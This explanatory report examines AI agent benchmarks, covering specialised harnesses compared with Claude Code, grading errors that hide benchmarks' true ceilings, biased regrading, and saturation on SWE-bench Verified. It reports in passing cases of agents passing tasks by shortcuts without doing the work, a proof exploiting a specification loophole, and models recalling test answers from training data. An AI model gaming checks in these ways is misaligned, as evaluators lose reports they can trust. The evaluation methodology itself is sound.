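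El Agente Quntur is a specialised tool for quantum chemistry, which calculates the properties of molecules from the behaviour of their electrons. Its 58 agents have separate jobs, such as building molecular structures, consulting manuals and papers, and writing input files for the quantum chemistry program ORCA. Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Code in *El Agente Quntur*, running each of 17 exercises five times. Quntur averaged 90.5 out of 100, and Claude Code averaged 61.7.

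The two systems were well matched. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 at high reasoning effort, except that two of the five Claude Code runs used a higher setting, which did not help. Claude Code had ORCA, basic instructions for using it, and web search. It also used far more tokens, an average of 110.4 million compared with Quntur's 28.3 million.

Claude Code could usually write a valid ORCA input file, but it often calculated the wrong thing. One exercise asked for chemical shifts, which chemists obtain by comparing a molecule with a reference substance. Four of the five runs left out one or both of the reference calculations. In another exercise, all five runs kept a flat structure for an excited formaldehyde molecule, whose stable shape is a pyramid. A calculation on the wrong structure can still finish without an error message.

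The comparison's weakness is its grading. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues wrote the exercises and the marking schemes, and members of the team did the marking. The schemes award points for planning, building structures, preparing and running the input, and analysing the results, which is close to how Quntur divides its work. This may have favoured Quntur, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of almost 29 points, given the specific scientific errors the team documented.

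Quntur's lead may not require 58 agents. Claude Code had no specialised advice on checking structures or choosing methods, and a few pages of it might have prevented many of its mistakes. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues do not rule out that a capable single agent could learn to work this way. The comparison also used a 2025 model, and outsiders cannot repeat it with a newer one because Quntur's source code is not public.

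### Setting up software

Before an agent can test or repair a software project, someone has to install the right versions of everything the project needs. HerAgent, a specialised tool for this job, divides the installation into blocks and saves the state of the machine after each one. If a later step fails because of an earlier mistake, HerAgent can go back to the block where the mistake occurred. At the end, it repeats the whole installation on a clean machine.

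Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared HerAgent's scores with published scores for general-purpose agents that used the same models. HerAgent's headline scores count a project as a success if any of three runs succeeded. The last column gives its average score across the three runs.

| Benchmark | Model | General-purpose agent | HerAgent, best of three | HerAgent, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench | GPT-4o-mini | AutoGPT, 8.0% | 70.0% | 60.7% |
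| Repo2Run-Bench | GPT-4o | SWE-agent, 9.0% | 87.1% | 70.6% |
| SetupBench | GPT-4.1 | OpenHands, 46.3% | 70.4% | 58.6% |

HerAgent's lead over AutoGPT and SWE-agent is very large, but those results come from models released in 2024. OpenHands with GPT-4.1 is a more relevant baseline. If OpenHands's score comes from a single attempt, HerAgent's lead on equal terms is about 12 points rather than 24. In the first of its three runs, HerAgent set up only one more of the 54 projects than OpenHands did.

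With GPT-5.4, HerAgent reached 90.7% on SetupBench, or 72.8% for an average single run. Li and colleagues did not run a general-purpose agent with that model, so HerAgent's current lead over such agents is unknown. The closest available comparison is with a simplified version of HerAgent that works one command at a time and writes successful repairs into the final script. It reached 77.8%, seven projects fewer than the full tool, at about half the cost. A general-purpose coding agent might do better than this simplified version, as Codex did against the stripped-down version of PentestGPT V2.

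HerAgent's advantage in cost was larger. With GPT-4.1 it spent $0.12 per project and OpenHands spent $2.20.

### Building customer-service agents

The largest gap is on τ^τ-Bench, which tests whether a coding agent can build a working customer-service agent for a business. The coding agent receives the company's records, access to its systems, and a budget for running the finished agent. Some tasks also include a simulated client who knows things that aren't in the records. The finished agent then deals with simulated customers, and the score depends on whether it gives them the right outcome.

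In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the best of six systems was Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. The agents it built scored 23.9%, while reference agents built by an expert working with a model scored 82.2%.

The 58-point gap shows that much better agents are possible, but it is no evidence that a specialised builder would do better than Claude Code, because the reference agents were not made with a competing specialised tool. The expert was one of the benchmark's authors and worked from the correct rules, while the coding agents had to infer them from the records. For each task, Shi and colleagues also used the strongest reference agent they had built, but each coding agent had only one try.

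The gap also varies greatly by industry. Claude Code's agents scored 72.8% for a shop, 55.9% for an airline and 48.2% for a telephone company, but only 5.9% for a bank. The bank's rules contain 2,969 separate facts, and no other business has more than 155. In the largest banking tasks, the coding agents opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and searched the rest by keyword. They also asked the client at most four questions, although 20 to 25 requirements could be learned only by asking.

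Some of this failure may be easy to correct. In one telephone-company test, the score rose from 31% to 67% when Shi and colleagues added a single line of advice to sort requests by type and review each action before taking it. A specialised tool could include that advice, but a user could also give it to Claude Code.

### Which advantages a stronger model would remove

The cases suggest several reasons for a specialised tool's lead, and better models will not affect them all equally.

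A specialised tool is most likely to lose its advantage to a stronger model when that advantage comes from a procedure the model could follow without help, such as reading the relevant files, checking a molecule's structure or restarting a game at the right time. This already happened in the Rust proof experiment, where a fixed procedure helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. The GAIA results suggest that the advantage disappears on easy tasks first, and that structure can remain useful on hard ones for some time.

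The evidence is more mixed for *knowledge that the model lacks*. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) tested models on programming with recent software frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 6.1% of the tasks by itself, and 34.2% in Claude Code with the frameworks' documentation and source code. Claude Code could also run the programs it wrote, so the documents explain only part of the gain. Standard ways of specialising a model, such as further training on the documents, did not raise the pass rate, but the paper tested these only on a small, older model.

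The training data for later models will cover those frameworks. It still won't include a bank's internal rules or anything published after training ended, so somebody will have to supply that information. The KOCO-BENCH results suggest that a general-purpose agent can use such information without a harness built for the field.

*Tools that the agent cannot write for itself* will stay useful for longer. A coding agent can write a short script, but it can't readily produce its own equivalent of ORCA or a specially trained theorem prover. A stronger model may be able to replace simple tools and use complex ones better. But general-purpose agents can use complex tools too, so these tools don't necessarily give a specialised harness an advantage. Claude Code had access to ORCA in the chemistry comparison, and in *AIProver* its score on Lean proofs nearly doubled when it could use a trained prover.

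*Lower cost* may also remain an advantage as models improve. Cheaper models reduce the bill for both kinds of system, so a specialised harness that needs a tenth of the text can remain ten times cheaper. A stronger general-purpose agent would narrow the difference only if it took fewer unproductive steps. Saving two dollars per software project is trivial for one project but adds up to $200,000 over 100,000 projects.

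The last possible reason is *fitting to the benchmark*, in which developers tune a harness to the mistakes they see on a particular set of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of the specialised harnesses in their data may not work as well elsewhere. A stronger model may erase such a lead by solving the same tasks without the tuning, but testing on new tasks can expose it sooner. HerAgent's results are somewhat reassuring because they cover four benchmarks made by other teams, whereas Quntur's lead over Claude Code rests on 17 exercises written by Quntur's developers.

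## How grading errors hide the true ceiling

A benchmark's *nominal ceiling* is a 100% pass rate. Saturation depends on its *true ceiling*, which is lower if some tasks are impossible or the grader rejects right answers. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible and the answer key is wrong for another 15. A system that does everything right then scores 80%. One that scores 78% has almost nothing left to gain, although it seems to fail more than a fifth of the tasks.

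Finding a benchmark's true ceiling requires checking its tasks and grading, because the saturation index cannot reveal it. Researchers have done these checks for CORE-Bench and for CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs.

### CORE-Bench Hard

CORE-Bench Hard, the most difficult of CORE-Bench's three levels, has 45 tasks. In each, the agent has to answer questions about one paper's results.

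In the specialised CORE-Agent harness, Opus 4.5 solved 19 tasks (42%). Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the model in Claude Code, where it solved 35 (78%) under the same grading. The change did not help every model. The leaderboard's pages for *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* give these scores, and the table uses the better of two reasoning settings for CORE-Agent:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
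|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Each score comes from a single run. Opus 4.1's lead in the specialised harness is four tasks, less than one standard error, so it could easily be luck. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is almost four standard errors.

Carlini also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. To make the answer key, the benchmark's makers had run each paper's code three times. For a numerical answer, they accepted anything inside a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of another run 19 times out of 20:

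mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the runs gave 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, the grader would accept any answer from about 95.6 to 96.6. But if a program gives exactly the same result every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number, so the grading was strictest for the papers that reproduced perfectly. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected "96.12".

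Other tasks had more than one reasonable answer. One question asked for the colour of a line that appears in two plots, in a different colour in each.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the benchmark's makers reviewed Opus 4.5's answers by hand. They regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that had become impossible because its data had disappeared from the web. These changes raised the score to 95%.

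The published counts do not add up. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives the corrected score as 95.5%, or 42 of 44 tasks, matching the announcement that the agent failed only two. But the 35 original passes and the eight regraded tasks make 43. Perhaps the agent had already passed one of the eight, or the removed task had originally counted as a pass. Either way, the recorded failures fell from ten to two, so errors in the benchmark caused eight of the original ten.

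If Opus 4.5 had also solved those last two tasks, the original grader would have given it 37 out of 45, or 82%. Its 78% was therefore close to the highest score it could get. An agent that reported more decimal places might have passed some tasks that Opus 4.5 failed, so the ceiling is not exactly the same for every agent.

The change of harness accounted for about 36 points of the 53-point rise, and the corrections for about 18. But the makers published a corrected score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The leaderboard shows it beside the other systems' uncorrected scores, some of which may also be too low.

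### Why strict grading did no visible harm at 20%

When the makers built the benchmark, the best agent scored about 20%. A grader that rejects right answers can only hurt an agent that produces them. If an agent gets a share p of the tasks right and the grader rejects a share e of right answers, then

measured score = p × (1 − e)

and the agent loses p × e. The grader had rejected seven or eight of Opus 4.5's 42 right answers, so e was about 18%. At that rate, an agent that gets 95% of the tasks right loses 17 points.

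A weak agent loses much less to grading errors. Suppose it gets 11 of the 45 tasks right and the grader rejects two of them. It scores 20% instead of 24%, and the two wrong verdicts are among 36 recorded failures. Someone who read ten of those failures at random would have about an even chance of seeing neither.

The early agents may have lost even less than this to grading errors, because many never reached an answer. Nadgir and colleagues point out that conflicts between software versions were among these agents' most common failures. Stronger agents got past this stage and sometimes solved the task correctly in a way the benchmark's makers had not expected.

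The last few failures on a benchmark are the ones most worth checking for grading errors. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. It also recommends writing a reference solution for each task and checking that it passes the grader. It cites METR tasks that told agents to reach a certain score while the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions failed.

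In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect many such cases and argue that evaluators should read agents' logs as well as their scores. They found that faulty and ambiguous tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, had led evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how often leading agents could pass the same task five times in a row.

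### CLEVER's faulty answer key

CLEVER has 161 problems, adapted from HumanEval. The agent reads a description in English and then has to do four things in Lean:

1. Write a formal specification of what the program should do.
2. Prove that this specification is equivalent to a reference specification written by the benchmark's authors, which the agent could not see during the first step.
3. Write the program.
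4. Prove that the program satisfies the reference specification.

A problem counts as solved end to end only if all four steps succeed. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best systems solved one problem out of 161 within a ten-minute limit.

The 2026 audit *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* tested three newer agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. All three had Lean tools and instructions, and at least an hour per attempt. They could also report that a task was impossible, with an argument or a counterexample.

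The auditors used the agents' reports to find errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. They sent every finding to CLEVER's authors, who accepted them all.

Some of the faulty references describe the wrong program. One describes decryption instead of encryption, and another requires the smallest prime number instead of the largest. But 48 of the 80 contain mistakes in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common is writing "and" instead of "if … then". One reference should require the output to have a certain form *if* the input consists of letters. Instead, it requires that the input consists of letters *and* the output has that form. No program can satisfy this when the input contains a digit, so a correct program fails.

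Four problems also have faults in parts that the agent cannot change. One would require proving the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about sequences of whole numbers.

### How one reference rejects valid answers

A sound reference can still reject a good specification, because an English description often has more than one reasonable reading. Problem 30 is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Given −1, 2, −4, 5 and 6, it should return 2, 5 and 6. The reference accepts these numbers in any order, while the agent's specification requires them in their original order.

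Both readings are defensible, but they are not equivalent, because a program that returns 6, 5, 2 satisfies the reference and violates the agent's specification. No proof of equivalence can exist, so the agent fails the problem, even though its specification is stricter and every program that satisfies it also satisfies the reference.

The audit found 13 problems of this kind, and more guidance did not solve them. With a more detailed prompt and example inputs, Claude Code wrote 157 specifications that the audit counted as valid, up from 147, but the number that matched the reference fell from 59 to 56. The auditors then asked it for every reasonable reading of the 105 problems it had not matched with the detailed prompt. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote matched the reference, and these covered 11 problems.

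The agents' results depend heavily on which problems and which rule an evaluator uses:

| Measure | Problems | Claude Code | Codex | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official end-to-end rule | 161 | 59 (36.6%) | 56 (34.8%) | 35 (21.7%) |
| Official rule, sound problems only | 78 | 59 (75.6%) | 55 (70.5%) | 35 (44.9%) |
| Program proved against a sound reference | 78 | 70 (89.7%) | 72 (92.3%) | 53 (67.9%) |
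| Program proved against the agent's own valid specification | 157 | 151 (96.2%) | 142 (90.4%) | 118 (75.2%) |

The audit's headline figure of 96.2% comes from the last row. There, the agent's own specification replaces the reference, so only the four problems with faulty fixed parts are left out. The row also counts a problem as solved if either of two runs succeeded. In the run with the more detailed prompt, Claude Code solved 92.4%. The 59 in the first row likewise combines several rounds of specifications.

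### A low score can conceal saturation

An agent that does only correct work can pass the official test on at most the 78 sound problems, or 48% of the benchmark. On 12 of those, it would also have to guess which reading the authors had chosen. Without them, 66 problems remain, or 41%. Claude Code passed 59 problems (37%), which is close to that limit, even though its near tie with Codex, the other leading system, at 35% looks like stagnation far below the maximum.

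A similar pattern had appeared in the same auditors' earlier comparison with specialised provers, part of which used CLEVER. The auditors supplied the specification and the program, so the provers only had to write the proof. Of the 49 CLEVER problems the auditors could use, 17 were faulty. Claude Code, with Opus 4.5 and Lean tools, proposed repairs for all 17, and the auditors retested the main provers on the repaired versions.

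| Prover | Sound problems solved (of 32) | Repaired problems solved (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 32 | 15 |
| Claude Code with Lean tools | 31 | 9 |
| Aristotle | 28 | 9 |
| Kimina-Prover | 7 | not tested |

Numina-Lean-Agent solved every sound problem, but it would have scored 65% on all 49 as originally written, and readers could not have told from that score that it had reached the ceiling. Claude Code solved just one fewer. Kimina-Prover solved far fewer, but it had a single attempt at each problem without feedback from Lean, so we can infer little from its result about how it would do with repeated attempts and feedback.

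The leaders' scores differed again on the repaired problems, with 15 solved against 9. This is weak evidence about the provers because there were so few problems and Claude wrote the repairs. But it suggests that faulty tasks can hide a difference between systems as well as the true ceiling. Repairing such tasks can make a benchmark useful again, whereas deleting them may leave only problems that the best systems have already mastered.

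### Whether regrading favours the agent

In both cases the corrections raised the agents' scores, and the method made this likely. CORE-Bench's makers reconsidered only the answers that the grader had rejected, so their review could raise scores but not lower them. The reviewers could also see the agent's answers, and a plausible answer can make a question seem more ambiguous.

Medical researchers face a similar problem with *discrepancy analysis*. In this method, a laboratory evaluates a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an older, imperfect one and rechecking only the patients on whom the two disagree. If both tests make the same mistake, nobody discovers it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, typically advises against this method because it produces biased estimates.

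For a benchmark, the full correction is

corrected score = (passes + false failures − false passes) / tasks

One-sided regrading adds the false failures and ignores the false passes. How much this matters depends on how many false passes there are.

#### False passes on CORE-Bench

Nadgir and colleagues later used language models to check the agents' logs for both kinds of error. They looked for whether an agent marked as failing had actually solved the task, whether one marked as passing had skipped the work or made the wrong calculation, and whether an agent could have found the answer in a file that was already there.

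Of the 45 tasks, 15 had errors and 20 had shortcuts. Four had both, so 31 were faulty. In one task, the agent had to run the code and report the label of the blue line in a plot. It could guess the label without running anything, because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Another task required only counting rows in an existing table.

The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7% on it, compared with 95.5% after the first regrading, and a drop of that size could easily be chance. Scores should have fallen sharply if shortcuts had produced most of the high ones. Codex reached 97.4% with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The benchmark was close to saturated, although the original review had not been thorough enough to establish this.

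CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, so the true ceiling of the new version is 100%, unless some of those passes are false. With Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent scored 82.1%, less than 8 points behind Claude Code. The gap had been almost 36 points on the original benchmark. The comparison is uneven because CORE-Agent had five hours per task and Claude Code had 45 minutes. Still, the smaller gap is a reason not to treat the original one as a fixed property of the two harnesses.

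The new review also treated failures and passes differently. People inspected every failure, but only the passes that a language model had flagged. *ReproBridge* (2026) indicates how much such a model can miss. It compared agents that worked from papers' original code with agents that worked from improved versions. Two people checked all 818 outcomes from eight randomly chosen papers and judged 39 invalid. As auditors, Codex missed 8 of these (20.5%) and Claude missed 15 (38.5%).

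Of the 39 invalid outcomes, 33 came from the original code and 6 from the improved versions. Errors this uneven can distort comparisons between conditions as well as overall scores.

Nadgir and colleagues also built a second set of tasks from other fields, such as physics and engineering. After a first audit, they examined the tasks that Codex had failed, removed five of them and regraded another. They then reported Codex's scores on the remaining 19 tasks. This step has the same one-sided bias as the original regrading, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

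#### False passes on CLEVER

Faulty references can also lead a benchmark to accept incorrect programs. A program that always answers "YES" satisfies one of CLEVER's references. Claude Code proved programs correct against faulty references on 34 problems, Codex on 33 and OpenHands on 24. Those proofs are valid in Lean, but they don't show that the programs match the English descriptions.

The equivalence test also has a loophole. It checks whether every program that satisfies one specification also satisfies the other, and vice versa. If no program can satisfy either specification, the two are trivially equivalent. Claude Code proved two such equivalences.

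These errors did not inflate the count of 59 problems that Claude Code solved under the official rule, since all 59 have sound references. This is because the rule also requires the agent's specification to match the reference, and an agent that understands the problem will seldom reproduce the reference's mistake.

#### Who judged validity

The finding that half of CLEVER's references are faulty is well supported. The benchmark's own authors checked each error, and they had little reason to exaggerate the flaws in their work. The auditors based their list on Claude's runs, but GPT-5.4 and Kimi, run separately, flagged 77 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper function.

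The 96.2% figure is less certain because it depends on the agents' own verdicts that their specifications were valid. The auditors inspected Claude's verdicts and found them reliable, but the CLEVER team did not review them. Later attempts to prove programs correct occasionally exposed mistakes in specifications that had passed the comparison, so some verdicts were too lenient. The results of about 90% and 92% on the 78 sound references are better evidence that the benchmark is nearly saturated for proof writing, because Lean checked every proof and nobody had to judge the agent's specification.

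The person who reported CORE-Bench's grading errors worked for the company whose agent benefited. The benchmark's makers spent three days validating his results, a real safeguard, but they could see the agent's answers while doing so.

An evaluator's interests matter most when the correct answer is disputed. Anthropic describes a test in which Opus 4.5 had to help a customer with a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, but Anthropic considered its solution better for the user. The airline might well disagree, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge because it sells the model.

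*BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, ranked Claude Opus 5 seventh, largely because it broke the required output format on three tasks. On one, it replaced the specified column names with its own. Without those tasks, it would have come second, with 0.455 against the leader's 0.458. *BixBench3* still counted these as the agent's errors, because the instructions were explicit and most other models had followed them.

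That distinction is sensible. Anthropic recommends that a task description make clear everything the grader checks. By this standard, Opus 5's column names were a mistake, but an agent is not at fault when it has to guess which of two plots a question means. Dropping the three tasks for every model would still favour Opus 5, because its failures determined which tasks to drop.

#### What a symmetric audit would require

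The safest audit starts with the tasks instead of the agent's answers. *PaperRepro* (2026) did this for REPRO-Bench, which tests whether agents can assess the reproducibility of social science papers. It compared all 112 tasks with public reproduction reports and the papers' code. Three reviewers independently examined each suspected error, settled their disagreements by discussion, and found 13 faulty tasks. Because the evidence came from outside the benchmark, the corrections did not depend on what any agent had answered.

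When auditors need to look at answers, they should check passes as well as failures, without knowing the original grade or which system gave the answer. They should first write down the rule for an acceptable answer, then apply it to every system on the leaderboard. They should report how many grades changed in each direction. If they repair or remove a faulty task, they should do so for every system.

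Checking passes as well as failures adds little work on a small benchmark. For CORE-Bench, it would have meant checking 35 passes in addition to the ten failures. On a larger benchmark, a random sample can be enough. If auditors check 30 randomly chosen passes and find no false ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one pass in ten is false.

A sample can also test the grader across its whole range of scores. For BixBench3, experts rated 25 outputs from one model, chosen to include high, middling and low automatic scores. The experts' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the automatic scores. Reviewing only the low scores could not have shown whether the grader was also too generous.

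## Signs that a benchmark has stopped separating systems

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects, has shown most of the signs that it no longer separates systems, but it also shows how those signs can mislead.

Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, trace scores on the original SWE-bench back to 1.96% in October 2023. Some of its tasks were impossible or had faulty tests, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. It announced the new set in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024). The top score on that set had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

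A graph from 2% to 95% therefore joins two different tests. Part of the early rise came from removing bad tasks.

### The top scores are within measurement error

If the gaps between the leading systems are small enough to be due to chance, their order on the leaderboard means little. An evaluator can check this by comparing each gap with its standard error, preferably task by task, or by calculating the saturation index.

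Anthropic's June 2026 table lists scores of 95.5% for Mythos 5, 93.9% for Mythos Preview, 88.6% for Opus 4.8 and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If we treat these as independent scores on 500 tasks, the top two are about 1.1 standard errors apart, but Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about 4. So the benchmark could not rank the top two models, though it could still separate them from Opus 4.8.

The table also lists Claude Fable 5, at 95%. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards, so a near tie between them is not evidence of saturation. Several versions of one model at the top of a leaderboard will make a benchmark look more saturated than it is.

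Having too few tasks can produce the same false alarm.

### A plain baseline is level with the specialised tools

The harness made a large difference in SWE-bench's early days. Michels and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 1.74% without one, and that systems which put GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a harness reached 12% to 20% during 2024. A very simple harness is now a standard way to run the test. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports independent tests that mostly use a loop with a command line and two file-editing tools.

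On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the latest version of the command-line benchmark, a minimal harness can now do about as well as a full one. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex. In the minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, it scored 81% when the leaderboard's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic did. The two mini-SWE-agent runs differed by about as much as the two harnesses did.

A tie between a general-purpose coding agent and a specialised tool is a sign of saturation only if both had the same model, information and budget. Otherwise, the agent may have matched the tool's score because it had a newer model or extra help. If both scores are low, even a fair tie leaves room for a new tool to score higher.

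### Changing the model matters more than changing the tool

On XBOW, switching Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25 points, while the specialised tools led Codex by less than 10 points when both used the same model. Such a benchmark has become mainly a test of models, and it may keep ranking them well for years after it stops being useful to people who build tools.

An evaluator can check whether a benchmark still separates systems by running several models in several tools on the same tasks. The result depends on which models and tools the evaluator picks, as it did in the conflicting studies of harnesses. It is best to choose models that a user might seriously consider and to include at least one tool whose design differs a lot from the others.

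### Repeated runs reorder the systems

If the top systems change order when an evaluator reruns the benchmark, one run isn't enough to rank them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary from run to run. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks.

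The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results still varied with the temperature set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to try different solutions.

A standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs was common. With that much noise, a system that is really 2 points worse than another will come out ahead in about one in six single-run comparisons. To detect a true gap of d points four times out of five, each system needs about

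runs = 2 × 1.5² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. This gives 9 runs for a 2-point gap and 36 for a 1-point gap, the same numbers that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes from a power analysis of this experiment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not a universal constant, so evaluators need to measure the variation on their own benchmark.

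Results on individual tasks can change a great deal without much effect on the ranking, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two equivalent runs.

When a few closely ranked systems swap places between runs, they are hard to tell apart, but the benchmark can still separate the others. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents on every task three times. An agent's result on the same task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, yet the same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds, and the only changes in rank were swaps within two groups of close competitors. The rank correlation between rounds (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.79 to 0.86.

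### A tie that comes from the harness

More runs do not expose every false tie. These are averages over ten runs from the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, with each model at its recommended temperature:

| Model | R2E-Gym harness | nano-agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 31.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 34.9% | 63.5% |

An evaluator who had used only R2E-Gym could easily have mistaken a limit of one model in one harness for a limit of open-weight models, and blamed the benchmark's stagnation on those models. In R2E-Gym, two models tied at about 35%, and ten runs of each would have made the tie look very reliable. In nano-agent, the simpler harness, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks.

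The R2E-Gym harness suits some models better than others. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers used R2E-Gym in training, scored slightly higher with it. Qwen3-32B, the model they built DeepSWE-preview from, also scored higher, by about 6 points at temperature zero. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points lower.

A weak shared harness can also lower every score on a leaderboard. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and re-evaluated key models, and their scores rose significantly. Some of the earlier failures must therefore have come from the set-up rather than the models.

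On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's old harness, Terminus-2, timed out 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent at one reasoning setting because of how Terminus-2 waited for commands to finish.

When several models get similar middling scores, the harness may be limiting their scores. Running at least two of the models in a second harness that someone else built can help test this. Timeouts, exhausted budgets and rejected tool calls in the logs also suggest that the harness is the limit.

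### Most of the remaining failures are grading faults

If most of the answers recorded as failures are actually correct, the top systems are close to the benchmark's true ceiling, as they were on CORE-Bench and CLEVER. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for such grading errors after progress had slowed and the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in about 82 tasks (59.4%).

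The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail missing from the bug report. For example, the tests for one task on Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the report, so a working fix that uses a different name fails.

In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for work that the task description didn't request. For example, one task is based on a change that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of the bugs, but its tests cover all three.

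If no system could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6% (418 out of 500), only 2.7 percentage points above the top score of 80.9%. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, which would put the maximum at 90% to 95%.

Four months later, Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so the slowdown had not marked a lasting ceiling. It failed only 22 or 23 tasks on average, which means it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty.

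OpenAI described these faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", but a model may be able to guess some of the unstated requirements. Contamination is the more worrying possibility. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

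OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they could reproduce from memory. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all produced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and the corrected line of code when given little more than the task's identification number.

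This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how many points they gained as a result, and OpenAI published no estimate. OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real ability is stronger than the evidence supports, although the faulty tests alone are a good reason to distrust small gains.

An audit of failures also misses wrong fixes that the benchmark accepted. Michels and colleagues cite a study of the top 30 SWE-bench agents in which about one in five accepted fixes was wrong.

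### Developers stop reporting the score

OpenAI said it dropped SWE-bench Verified because of the faulty tests and the contamination, and did not argue that the leading models had tied. It asked other developers to drop the benchmark too, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, in the meantime.

Developers sometimes cite saturation as their reason for dropping a benchmark. Anthropic plans to stop reporting GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, which it calls saturated after Mythos 5 scored 94.1%.

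HumanEval has mostly disappeared from reports on new models. Anthropic's June 2026 summary of coding, mathematics and other results has no HumanEval row. Michels and colleagues put leading models at 95% or above and attribute most of the remaining errors to faults in the dataset, but they estimated the recent part of the curve because they found no single published figure for it. At 95%, a model fails about eight of the 164 problems, so there is little improvement left to report.

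As with MMLU, a missing score is weak evidence of saturation by itself, because the developer may have omitted it over cost or a poor result. Continued reporting doesn't prove that a benchmark is still useful, since Anthropic published SWE-bench Verified scores four months after OpenAI had called on everyone to stop reporting them.

The other signs are harder to check when some developers don't publish their scores. Anthropic's table has no SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.5, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI's model was level with the leaders. According to Michels and colleagues, most of the recent points on the benchmark's curve are Anthropic models, because other laboratories largely do not publish a score when they release a model. The latest part of the curve therefore mainly shows one company's progress. Independent testers such as Epoch AI can fill some of the gaps, and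 a developer's stated reasons for not publishing a score are also worth reading.

### The same systems spread out on another test

A second test can reveal differences between systems that score alike on the first. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents problems from EsoLang-Bench, which tests programming in deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck, for example, has eight one-character commands and no variables, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play.

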